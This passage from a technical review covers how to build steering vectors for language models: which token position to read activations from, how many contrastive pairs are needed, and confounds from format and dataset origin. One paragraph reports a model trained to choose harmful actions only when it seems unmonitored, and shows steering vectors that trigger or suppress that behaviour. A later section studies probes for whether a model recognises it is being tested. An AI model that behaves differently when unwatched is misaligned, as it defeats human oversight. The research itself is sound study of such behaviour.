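The most extensive comparison of template tokens is by Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 512 concepts in five classes: fears, places people love, personas, academic experts and moods. For each concept, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half the prompts began with a prefix that activated the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage.

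Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. The researchers extracted directions from each token separately and used them to steer nearly all layers. GPT-4o then judged whether the steered model's answers to five questions expressed the concept.

They also tried choosing the token separately at each layer, using attention. When a model updates a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers added up the weights that each template token gave to the tokens of the prefix, and at each layer chose the token with the largest total on any prompt:

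$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p).$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the weight token $t$ gives to token $j$ at layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The rule uses only the prompts for extracting the direction, so test scores can't affect which token it selects.

Most of the table below is for the paper's main extraction method, which trains a predictor to detect whether a prompt has the prefix, then takes the direction the predictor is most sensitive to. The last two columns are for the difference in means.

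| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average | Moods, difference in means | Average, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% | 53.9% | 49.4% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% | 80.8% | 24.3% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% | 97.1% | 42.1% |
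| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% | 97.8% | 40.0% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% | 97.8% | 74.4% |

Fears and moods need different tokens, which are only two places apart. Moving from the opening marker to the closing marker lowers success from 74.5% to 10.3% for fears and raises it from 72.5% to 99.0% for moods. (Davarmanesh and colleagues give the lower figure for fears as about 9% in their text.) Earlier work on the same benchmark had used the closing marker for every concept, so hundreds of concepts looked impossible to steer because of the choice of token. The experiment doesn't show why fears and moods differ.

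The attention rule averages 78.2%, against 61.3% for the best single token. Choosing the best fixed token for each class after seeing the results would give 73.5%. Almost all of the gap between that figure and the attention rule's average comes from the experts class, where the rule scored 78.6% and the best fixed token 54.7%. For fears, places, personas and moods, the rule does about as well as the best fixed token, which is still useful because the rule doesn't require knowing that token in advance.

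The absolute figures are probably too high, because the researchers took the best score for each question over six steering strengths. A direction that worked 30% of the time at each strength would score 88% this way if the six attempts were independent. Answers at neighbouring strengths are usually similar, so the real inflation would be smaller. It also affects every row of the table, so the ranking of the tokens is more reliable than the percentages.

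Besides the concept, the prefixed and unprefixed prompts differ in their statements and their length. Because the statements differ, the topics balance only by chance, as in any loosely matched design. The prefix also makes every positive prompt longer, which moves the template tokens to later positions. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that choosing the token with the largest difference between the two sets worked less well than choosing it by attention. They suggest that some large differences come from position and other properties unrelated to the concept.

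Using each statement once with the prefix and once without it would balance the topics exactly. Giving the negative prompts a neutral prefix with the same number of tokens would remove the shift in position.

The attention rule requires knowing which tokens introduce the concept. These tokens are known for opposed instructions and for one-word pairs, where one could measure how much each later token attends to the mood word. In a story that conveys sadness throughout, no specific set of tokens introduces the concept.

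### Before the response or across it

Persona vectors, such as those in *Persona Vectors in Games*, come from averaging activations over the response tokens. The alternative is to use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model responds.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared these options in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had 20 targets, including happy and sad responses, mentions of things such as coffee, refusal, and nonsensical answers. Each vector came from 16 source texts. The source was an instruction with a question, the same followed by an answer that showed the behaviour, or the answer alone. The average success rates over the three models were:

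| Source text | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best position was the last token before the answer, and answers alone gave the worst vectors, even though they contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that this is because steering works best with activations from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. Later activations can represent what the model has already written without having much influence on what it writes next.

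They tested this with 16 tasks in which the model has to complete a relation, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once the model has written "small", the task is over, so the later activations don't have to prepare any more of the answer. As expected, vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. In a happy response, however, the model is still preparing more happy text as it writes each sentence. This may be why averaging over the prompt and answer works fairly well for behaviours that continue throughout a response.

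Ye and colleagues originally reported the best result over many layers and strengths, which could favour some positions by luck. They then repeated the main comparisons, choosing the layer and strength on separate questions. The last prompt token still beat the averaged answer by 20 percentage points in Llama, 29 in Qwen and 28 in Gemma, only 2 or 3 points less than before.

This check doesn't settle the question for persona vectors. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues, who introduced those vectors, reached a different conclusion for a small set of traits. None of the six conditions in the table exactly matches Chen and colleagues' method, which averages over the response alone but keeps the instruction in context while the model writes the response. The closest is probably the mean over prompt and answer, which came second overall and did slightly better than the last prompt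 token in Qwen (52.7% against 50.6%), but the check on separate questions didn't include it. The happy and sad targets were also only two of the seven styles, and Ye and colleagues averaged the styles together before combining them with the other targets.

The last token before the answer also represents the question and the format of the conversation. To study what to subtract at this position, Ye and colleagues also built prompts with an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer, then removed the instruction and examples but kept the final question and the start of the answer. In Gemma and Qwen, the last-token activations of the full and shortened prompts had cosines of 0.77 and 0.82, so most of the activation was unrelated to the target.

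Subtracting the shortened prompt from its full version worked better than subtracting separately written neutral prompts. For vectors based on means, it raised success from 60.1 to 86.3% in Gemma, from 34.8 to 54.6% in Llama and from 58.4 to 72.5% in Qwen. This favours close matching at the end of the prompt, but the neutral prompts also had their own instructions and examples, which the shortened prompts lacked. These scores are also the best over all layers and strengths tried.

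### Averaging over many tokens

Whether averaging helps depends on how much of the text expresses the concept. If each of 20 tokens contains a difference of length 1 in the same direction, the mean difference also has length 1, and the variation between tokens partly cancels. If only one token contains it, the mean has length 0.05. Averaging over "At the wedding, the teacher was happy all afternoon" would include all the tokens before "happy", where the difference is zero.

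Nearly every token in a text reflects the text's language. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, extracted directions from English to other languages by running models on parallel sets of questions and answers. They found that the mean over all tokens worked consistently better than the last token alone. The emotion stories are closer to this case than to the teacher sentence, since the emotion should affect most of the text after the opening.

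Because the first token's activation is unusually large, an average over all of a text's tokens can depend on the text's length, as may have happened with the Reddit comments. To prevent this, a researcher can leave out the opening tokens or average over the same number of tokens in every text.

### Positions for answer letters

In answer-letter pairs, the letter is the token that differs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) read the activation at the letter and randomised which letter went with the behaviour, so that the letter's effect would cancel in the mean.

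Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, extracted a direction for whether the model recognises an evaluation, using the closing parenthesis after the letter instead. They located the parenthesis separately for each model because reading at a fixed index often gave them padding or the end-of-sequence token. The parenthesis is the same token across prompts, so the difference in activations doesn't directly include the letter's embedding, but attention can easily copy information about the letter from one token earlier. They didn't report a comparison with other positions, and some tokenizers may join the letter and the parenthesis into one token.

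Reading the activation before the answer letter doesn't avoid the problem either. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of scenarios in which the same behaviour was, for example, taboo in one and expected in the other. A question with lettered answers followed each scenario, and the researchers read the activation just before the model would choose a letter. They then changed which letter stood for which answer and steered the model with the original vector. On average, the vector still pushed the model towards the old letter more than towards the right answer.

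When they read the activation at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the push towards the old letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004, measured as a difference in probability. The result was similar in all 20 combinations of model and lettering, and rescaling the vector didn't restore the effect. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that the activation just before the answer represents what the model is about to write, which in a multiple-choice question is a letter.

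The low figure shows that using the earlier position removes the letter's influence, but it isn't evidence that the resulting vector steers the model's judgment well. This option also requires the scenarios in a pair to differ. In the original contrastive activation addition pairs, the texts are identical up to the letter, so the difference in activations is zero at every earlier position.

### Comparing positions on held-out data

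For each design, only a few positions are worth comparing:

| Design | Candidate positions |
|---|---|
| One word in a template | the mood word, averaged over its pieces; the next shared token; the last shared token |
| Answer letters | the letter; the closing parenthesis; the end of the scenario, if the scenarios differ |
| Opposed instructions | the end of the user's message; each template token after it; the mean over the response |
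| Stories or collected texts | the mean from a fixed token onwards; the last token of a question about the emotion placed after each text |

Based on the results for moods, the closing marker and the newline are the first template tokens to try when extracting a happy/sad direction from opposed instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model could need a different token.

If a researcher chooses the token position with the best test score, that score overestimates how well the position works. Suppose four positions all have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher tests each on 100 independent questions. The best of the four will score about 55% on average. Choosing among 32 layers as well gives 128 combinations, and the best would score about 63% if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it would still look like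 an improvement.

Kirtane and Huang avoided this by dividing each dataset into three parts, one for computing the vectors, one for choosing the settings and one for measuring the final result. They also put all translations of a question in the same part, so that no test question had appeared earlier in another language. If none of the settings improved on the unsteered model on the second part, they left the model unsteered.

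The same approach works for a happy/sad direction:

1. Divide the items into three parts, keeping all versions of an item together. With the small set of 12 items, each of the three frames can be one part.
2. Extract a direction from the first part at every candidate position and layer.
3. Choose the position, layer and steering strength on the second part, trying the same number of layers and strengths for each position.
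4. Measure the chosen direction once on the third part, alongside a default position fixed in advance, such as the last prompt token.
5. With a small set, rotate the parts and repeat, then check whether the same position wins each time.

For steering, steps 3 and 4 also need two separate sets of ordinary questions that don't mention mood, because a direction that distinguishes happy sentences from sad ones won't necessarily change what the model writes. If the researcher wants one direction for detecting happiness and another for steering, it makes sense to choose the token position for each separately.

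## Deciding how many pairs to use

Splitting the small happy/sad set into three parts, as suggested in the previous section, leaves only 8 of its 24 pairs for extracting a direction. Whether 8 are enough depends on how closely the differences from individual pairs agree; if they all pointed the same way, one pair would be enough.

### How fast the average settles

Suppose the difference from each pair is scaled to length 1, giving $d_1, \dots, d_n$. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine between the differences from two separate pairs, and let $\mu$ be the average of the $d_i$ over unlimited pairs of the same kind. If the pairs are independent, the dot product of two scaled differences averages $\mu \cdot \mu$, so $\mu$ has length $\sqrt{\rho}$.

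Now take the average of $n$ differences, $v_n$. Its squared length is the sum of $n^2$ dot products, divided by $n^2$. In $n$ of these products a difference meets itself, which gives 1, and the other $n(n-1)$ average $\rho$. The expected squared length is therefore

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

The dot product of $v_n$ and $\mu$ averages $\rho$. Dividing it by the two lengths gives, approximately,

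$$\cos(v_n, \mu) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

Ten pairs give a cosine of 0.90 when $\rho = 0.3$, but only 0.59 when $\rho = 0.05$. At $\rho = 0.05$, a hundred pairs give 0.92. The approximation works best when the noise is spread over many coordinates.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of pairs needed to reach a cosine of $c$:

$$n = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

| Average cosine between pairs ($\rho$) | Pairs for 0.90 | Pairs for 0.95 | Pairs for 0.99 |
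|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 22 | 115 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 84 | 444 |
| 0.05 | 81 | 176 | 936 |

The extra pairs needed for the last column are rarely worth collecting. Raising the cosine from 0.90 to 0.99 takes almost twelve times as many pairs, but it increases a fixed-length steering vector's push along $\mu$ by only a tenth. The cosine is also measured against $\mu$, and $\mu$ includes any bias that all the pairs share.

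Computing $\mu$ exactly would take unlimited pairs, but one can compare the vectors from two separate sets of $n$ pairs. Their expected cosine is the square of the expression above, $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. Zeng and colleagues split 100 one-word pairs into random halves, and the vectors from the two halves had a cosine of at least 0.91. This implies a $\rho$ of at least 0.17, so the vector from all 100 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.98 with the $\mu$ for their template.

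### Convergence with answer letters and with instructions

Braun measured convergence for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 answer-letter pairs (some with "Yes" and "No" instead of letters) and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. Most behaviours passed a cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. With $\rho = 0.06$, the formula gives similar values, 0.93 and 0.95.

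The lengths of the differences provide a separate check on $\rho$. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all differences have the same length, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, so $\rho$ was about 0.25 for the first group and at most 0.06 for the second. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 should then take about 13 pairs for the most steerable behaviours and at least 64 for the least steerable. In Braun's curves, the more steerable behaviours also generally converge faster.

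These cosines are slightly too high because the subsets overlap the reference. When the $n$ pairs are among the $N$ that make up the reference, the expected cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,(1+(N-1)\rho)}{N\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.05$, $n = 100$ and $N = 500$, the overlap only raises the cosine from 0.92 to 0.93. But if the differences had no direction in common, the direction from 100 of the 500 pairs would still have a cosine of 0.45 with the reference. The overlap therefore inflates the cosine most for behaviours whose pairs agree least. Comparing two sets with no pairs in common avoids this.

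Braun repeated the experiment with seven prompt types, which cover every combination of three additions to a question: an instruction, five example answers, and the answer at the end. When the prompts had opposed instructions and didn't end with an answer, most behaviours passed 0.95 with only 10 pairs, which requires a $\rho$ of about 0.5.

The instructions can explain much of this agreement. Braun wrote one pair of instructions per behaviour and used it with every question, so every difference includes whatever separates the two instructions. For wealth seeking, the positive instruction describes someone who prioritises accumulating wealth, and the negative one describes someone focused on altruism, ethics and the greater good. The resulting vector contrasts wealth seeking with altruism rather than with indifference to money, and adding more questions does not change that.

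Braun also gives convergence scores for each behaviour. For instructions alone, the scores range only from 0.96 to 1.00, and the six least steerable behaviours all score 0.99. For answer-letter pairs, the scores range from 0.19 to 0.91 and tend to be lower for the less steerable behaviours.

The behaviour that scored 0.19 had a standard deviation of 0.65, so some of its subsets must have given vectors pointing away from the reference. Noise spread over thousands of coordinates would almost never do that, but one strong source of variation, such as the answer letter, could. For a set like this, the formula's average doesn't show how much the vector depends on which pairs the researcher draws.

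### Stable vectors that disagree

Faster convergence didn't lead to better steering. Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs for each combination of behaviour and prompt type, then tested it on 500 other questions. All seven prompt types increased the average preference for the target answer, and none was clearly better than the others. But steering reduced that preference on 29 to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3 to 50%.

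Within a single prompt type, directional agreement helped predict which behaviours would steer well, but a prompt type with higher agreement didn't steer better. An instruction can raise agreement the same way a confound shared by every pair does.

The vectors from different prompt types also pointed in different directions. For the same behaviour, their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because with 200 or more pairs, repeated samples of one prompt type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. If a behaviour has one true direction, two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can't both be close to it. At least one of them must have a cosine of

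$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.07}{2}} = 0.73$$

or less with the true direction, so a vector can be stable and still be wrong.

However, there may not be a single correct direction. Braun read the activation at the answer when the prompt contained one and at the last token of the prompt when it didn't. The model computes different things at those two tokens, so each vector could be correct for its own position.

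The steering comparison has other limits:

- With 250 pairs, even the slower prompt types have mostly converged. Opposed instructions might still steer better than answer letters when a researcher has only 10 pairs.
- The test questions all had the plain multiple-choice format, which may have favoured vectors from prompts in that format.
- All seven types add something to the same questions. Braun concludes that better training data probably can't fix unreliable steering, but the experiment didn't try different questions.

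Braun varied the prompt type and the number of pairs together only when measuring convergence. Doing the same for steering would mean testing each prompt type with, for example, 10, 30, 100 and 250 pairs. The smaller sizes would need many random samples, because Braun found that with 5 to 30 pairs, vectors from the same prompt type differ enough to hide the differences between types.

### Steering with more or less data

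In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested how the amount of data affects steering by extracting vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B from different numbers of examples. Vectors from small sets worked best at low steering strengths. With larger sets, the behaviour kept getting stronger as the steering strength increased, and the text broke down at a higher strength. The paper shows curves for only one persona, a vegan, so the size of the benefit for other behaviours is less clear.

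The formula may explain why vectors from larger sets can be applied at higher strength. The part of $v_n$ along $\mu$ has an average length of $\sqrt{\rho}$ however many pairs there are, while the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/n}$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the part along $\mu$ has a length of 0.22, and the noise has a length of 0.31 with 10 pairs and 0.10 with 100. At the same strength, the vector from 100 pairs gives the same average push towards the behaviour with about a third of the noise.

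The whole vector also gets shorter, from 0.38 to 0.24. Bas and Novak saw a similar decrease in the raw difference between their positive and negative examples, even as steering improved. If the vectors are rescaled to a common length before steering, the smaller set should instead give a weaker push towards the behaviour.

The length of the difference vector is generally a poor guide to its quality. Over the 50 behaviours, its correlation with steering success was −0.05. Braun did find that success was related to the separation between positive and negative activations relative to their scatter. A long vector from widely scattered activations may be mostly noise.

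A small set of pairs sometimes produces much of the effect of a full set. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses (144 texts). Both responses in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept. The researchers then repeated the extraction with 6, 12, 36 and 72 texts. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few texts, while several methods that train an intervention needed more texts.

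The full effect was modest, though. Yang and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 2 for a combination of concept expression, relevance and fluency. With 24 texts, the difference in means raised the score by 0.21 in the larger model, compared with 1.06 for prompting the model to express the concept. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the score by 0.03, and scores typically varied with a standard deviation of 0.04 between vectors from different samples of 24 texts. A researcher with one such sample could easily get a vector that made the responses worse.

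In a separate test with all 144 texts, the gains were 0.35 in the larger model and 0.22 in the smaller one. So 24 texts produced about 60% of the full-data gain in the larger model and 12% in the smaller. These percentages are rough, since the two tests may have used different concepts and prompts. Yang and colleagues also kept the steering strength that worked best with the full data. Bas and Novak's results suggest that the smaller sets might have done better at a lower strength.

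Researchers often use a number of pairs in the low hundreds. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), for example, used 200 per behaviour. A stronger model rewrote each of the original model's answers in two opposite styles, such as one for experts and one for beginners. Because both texts in a pair come from the same answer, their differences should be more consistent across pairs than those between unrelated expert and beginner texts. With rewrites like these, 200 pairs may be more than enough for a stable vector, but the vector would still reflect any other consistent difference the rewriting model introduces, such as longer answers for beginners.

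### Directions from a single example

Another approach replaces averaging with gradient descent. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025), Dunefsky and Cohan optimised steering vectors on one training example. They argue that large contrasting datasets are often impractical to build and may capture spurious correlations.

The method needs a prompt and a continuation that the model should produce. It adds a trial vector to the activations at one layer, calculates the probability of the continuation, and changes the vector slightly to increase that probability. It repeats this many times. The researcher can instead lower the probability of an unwanted continuation, or do both at once. For a happy/sad direction, the prompt could be "How was your day?", with "It was wonderful" as the wanted continuation and "It was miserable" as the unwanted one.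 The two continuations form a minimal pair, although there is only one prompt.

The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests steering vectors on a model that others had trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Each vector was optimized on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it normally misbehaved. The people who trained the model had earlier tried contrastive activation addition, also using only prompts where it behaved well, but their vector led to harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

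This is a good reason to use the method when nobody knows which prompts trigger a behaviour, because positive examples are then impossible to collect. Positive examples of happiness are easy to write, so the main benefit would be saving effort.

Each vector is trained on a single example, but finding a good one takes more than one example. Vector quality varied with the training example, both in this experiment and in others on refusal. The figures above are for the best vector, though the median of the longer vectors also did well. A researcher has to train several vectors or adjust the settings, then check the results on further prompts. The post recommends using a small number of validation examples for this.

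A single example also can't separate the concept from the example's other features. A vector that makes "It was wonderful" more likely could represent happiness, enthusiasm or just a preference for the word "wonderful". Averaging over varied pairs would reduce the influence of any one word, but nothing in the optimisation does this. The directions that Arora and colleagues learned by gradient descent had a similar weakness, since they also had large effects when the correct continuations were arbitrary words.

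Gradient descent also doesn't always make better use of a small dataset. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains a vector to make the positive responses more likely. With 24 texts, it gained 0.07 in the smaller model, compared with 0.03 for the difference in means. In the larger model, it gained nothing, while the difference in means gained 0.21. This method trains on a set of responses instead of one chosen example, so the result doesn't directly contradict Dunefsky and Cohan.

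### The effective number of pairs

The convergence formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same template aren't, because they share the template's peculiarities. Suppose a set has $k$ templates with $m$ pairs each, and let $\tau$ be the within-template correlation, meaning the share of the variation between differences that comes from the template. The set is then as precise as

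$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\tau}$$

independent pairs. Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people from each household.

With 100 pairs from 5 templates and $\tau = 0.5$, the effective number is $100/(1 + 19 \times 0.5)$, or about 10. More pairs from the same templates add almost nothing, since the effective number can never exceed $k/\tau$:

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Effective number |
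|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 9.95 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The usual stability check doesn't detect this problem. Suppose differences from separate templates have an average cosine of 0.05. With $\tau = 0.5$, differences from the same template have an average cosine of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.53. The vector from all 100 pairs then has a cosine of 0.58 with the long-run average over templates, whereas 100 independent pairs would give 0.92. But randomly splitting each template's pairs into two halves will give vectors with a cosine of about 0.94, because both halves contain the same five templates. Putting two whole templates on one side and three on the other would give about 0.20, which reveals the problem.

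One can estimate $\tau$ from the cosines themselves. If $w$ is the average cosine within templates and $b$ the average between templates, then

$$\tau = \frac{w-b}{1-b}.$$

In the convergence formula, $\rho$ should be $b$. Averaging over all pairs of differences would include the high within-template cosines and make the set look better than it is.

The same calculation applies to anything that many pairs share, including instructions. Bas and Novak's standard set had 200 examples per behaviour, made by combining five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions each. Adding questions would average out the peculiarities of the questions, but not those of the ten prompts. Braun's instruction pairs are an extreme case, with 250 questions and only one pair of instructions. If half the variation came from the wording of the instructions, the 250 pairs would give about as much information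 as two independent pairs. Braun's vectors converged after 10 pairs because they were approaching the average for that one wording.

Mood words can limit a happy/sad set in the same way. If the vectors from different mood-word pairs had an average cosine of 0.35 with each other, similar to the vectors from different source words in *AutoLexSteer*, the average vector from the small set's four word pairs would have a cosine of 0.83 with the average over all suitable word pairs, even with unlimited sentences. Eight word pairs would raise this to 0.90. The vectors from different pairs of opposite mood words may agree more closely than this example assumes.

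### Planning the size of a set

A small pilot can show whether to spend effort on more pairs or on more templates. The researcher could write ten templates with two pairs each, using different mood words across templates, and calculate $w$ and $b$. Suppose the results are 0.6 and 0.2, so $\tau$ is 0.5. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the long-run average would take about 37 independent pairs. Several sets would provide that many:

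| Pairs per template | Templates needed | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 |
| 10 | 21 | 210 |

Two pairs per template is a reasonable choice here. One pair per template requires the fewest sentences, but the researcher couldn't measure how much pairs from the same template agree. Ten per template would require only seven fewer templates than two per template, but 154 more pairs. If a program fills in the templates, the extra pairs may take almost no work to write, but raters would still have to check them.

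The pilot estimates are uncertain, so the researcher should recalculate $w$ and $b$ on the full set, then divide it into halves that share no templates or mood words. If $\rho$ really is 0.2, two halves equivalent to about 18 independent pairs each should give vectors with a cosine of about 0.82. A much lower value would mean the set needs more templates or mood words. Once the halves agree, any remaining error comes mainly from what all the templates share.

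## Confounds from loosely matched prompts and ways to remove them

Even when two halves of a loosely matched dataset give similar vectors, both vectors can contain the same confounds, because the positive and negative texts often come from different sources. Researchers have measured the harm caused by differences between these texts in format, topic, answer label and correctness.

### Format and dataset origin

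To find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions, as examples of evaluation, from chat messages, as examples of real use. But benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as lettered options, and chat messages rarely do, so the probe can separate them by layout alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with a 2×2 design that crossed format with context:

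| | Evaluation | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | questions from three benchmarks | ShareGPT messages that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free form | opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The standard probe learned only from the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT messages, which had similar lengths. The crossed probe learned from all four groups. Both used the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 24, they classified these shares of each group as evaluation:

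| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned to detect format. When Devbunova rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal academic tone but left them in free form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. A difference in means computed from the same two groups would have the same fault, because the groups barely overlap in format.

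The drop from 94.5 to 7.2% is weak evidence that the crossed probe learned the difference between evaluation and real use. Devbunova concludes that it did, and Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also describe what it learned as a genuine context signal. But the crossed probe was trained on 80% of the data from every group and tested on the rest, while the standard probe was not trained on any rewritten messages. Both real-use groups also come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so a probe that detected ShareGPT content would get the same scores.

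The MuTual result makes this more likely. A single opening line of dialogue gives little sign that anybody is being tested, yet the crossed probe classified 100% of these lines correctly. It may have relied on features specific to the dataset, or just on length, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the other texts.

The crossed probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. This isn't decisive, because a harmful request doesn't have to look like a test. Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset. The best model ranked an evaluation prompt above a real-use one with probability 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. The model might represent the context without being able to report it, but the probe might equally be using dataset origin, which doesn't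 help the model classify the prompts.

A prompt's source dataset is easy to identify from activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time from raw activations, and 96.6% of the time from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of those is enough to determine the label.

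On new prompts from the same datasets, Fomin's probe for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one with probability 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the probability was 0.912. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar drop with 29 datasets, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best probe. New kinds of attack in the left-out datasets may also explain part of the drop. Even so, the crossed probe needs this kind of test, with several sources in each of the four groups and one of them left out of training.

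### A planted topic

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They then built two sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their basic vector was the mean activation for the target concept minus the average of the means for all the concepts.

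Steered text received a score from 0 to 2 for its combination of concept, relevance and fluency. The skewed set lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306. Its vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to it was at most 0.53. The topic part of the vector was about 1.6 times as long as the rest. In the earlier worked comparison, with topics split 70/30, the topic part was 0.8 times as long as the concept part.

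Xenos and colleagues then used the topic labels to remove the topic direction from the vector, and the score rose to 0.583. This is good evidence that the topic had lowered the score, because nothing else about the vector changed. The corrected vector scored slightly higher than the one from the natural mix, perhaps because that mix was also somewhat imbalanced, but with ten concepts the difference could also be chance.

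### Answer labels

Confounds can also come from the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tests Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones mostly captured a preference for one label.

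The model output "entailment", the label for statements that follow from the premise, almost every time. It therefore got nearly all of the 11,427 entailment problems right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong, so the vector contrasted entailment problems with contradictions.

Steering with this vector made the model recognise contradictions, but it also made the model report contradictions that weren't there. On entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4%. Adding the vector only at the token where the model writes its label was enough to fix the contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning fixed none. The vector was changing the label and leaving the reasoning alone. (Its sign is puzzling, since right minus wrong ought to point towards "entailment".)

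The same would happen with a small model that called every text happy. It would be right on every happy text and wrong on every sad one, so a vector meant to represent skill at recognising moods would be a happy/sad direction instead.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a separate direction for each kind of error a model makes on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered each question ten times. Liu sorted the wrong answers into missing knowledge, broken reasoning and "overthinking", defined as a long wrong answer to a question the model got right at least 60% of the time. The direction for each kind of error was the mean activation for correct answers minus the mean activation for that error.

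The three vectors had an average cosine of 0.820, and about 88% of each lay along a shared "incorrect" direction. The second figure adds little to the first, because three vectors of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.82 have, on average, $(1 + 2 \times 0.82)/3 = 0.88$ of their squared length along their common mean. Even three perpendicular vectors would have a third of their squared length there. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average cosine was 0.339 and the shared part was 59%, so the overlap depends heavily on the model.

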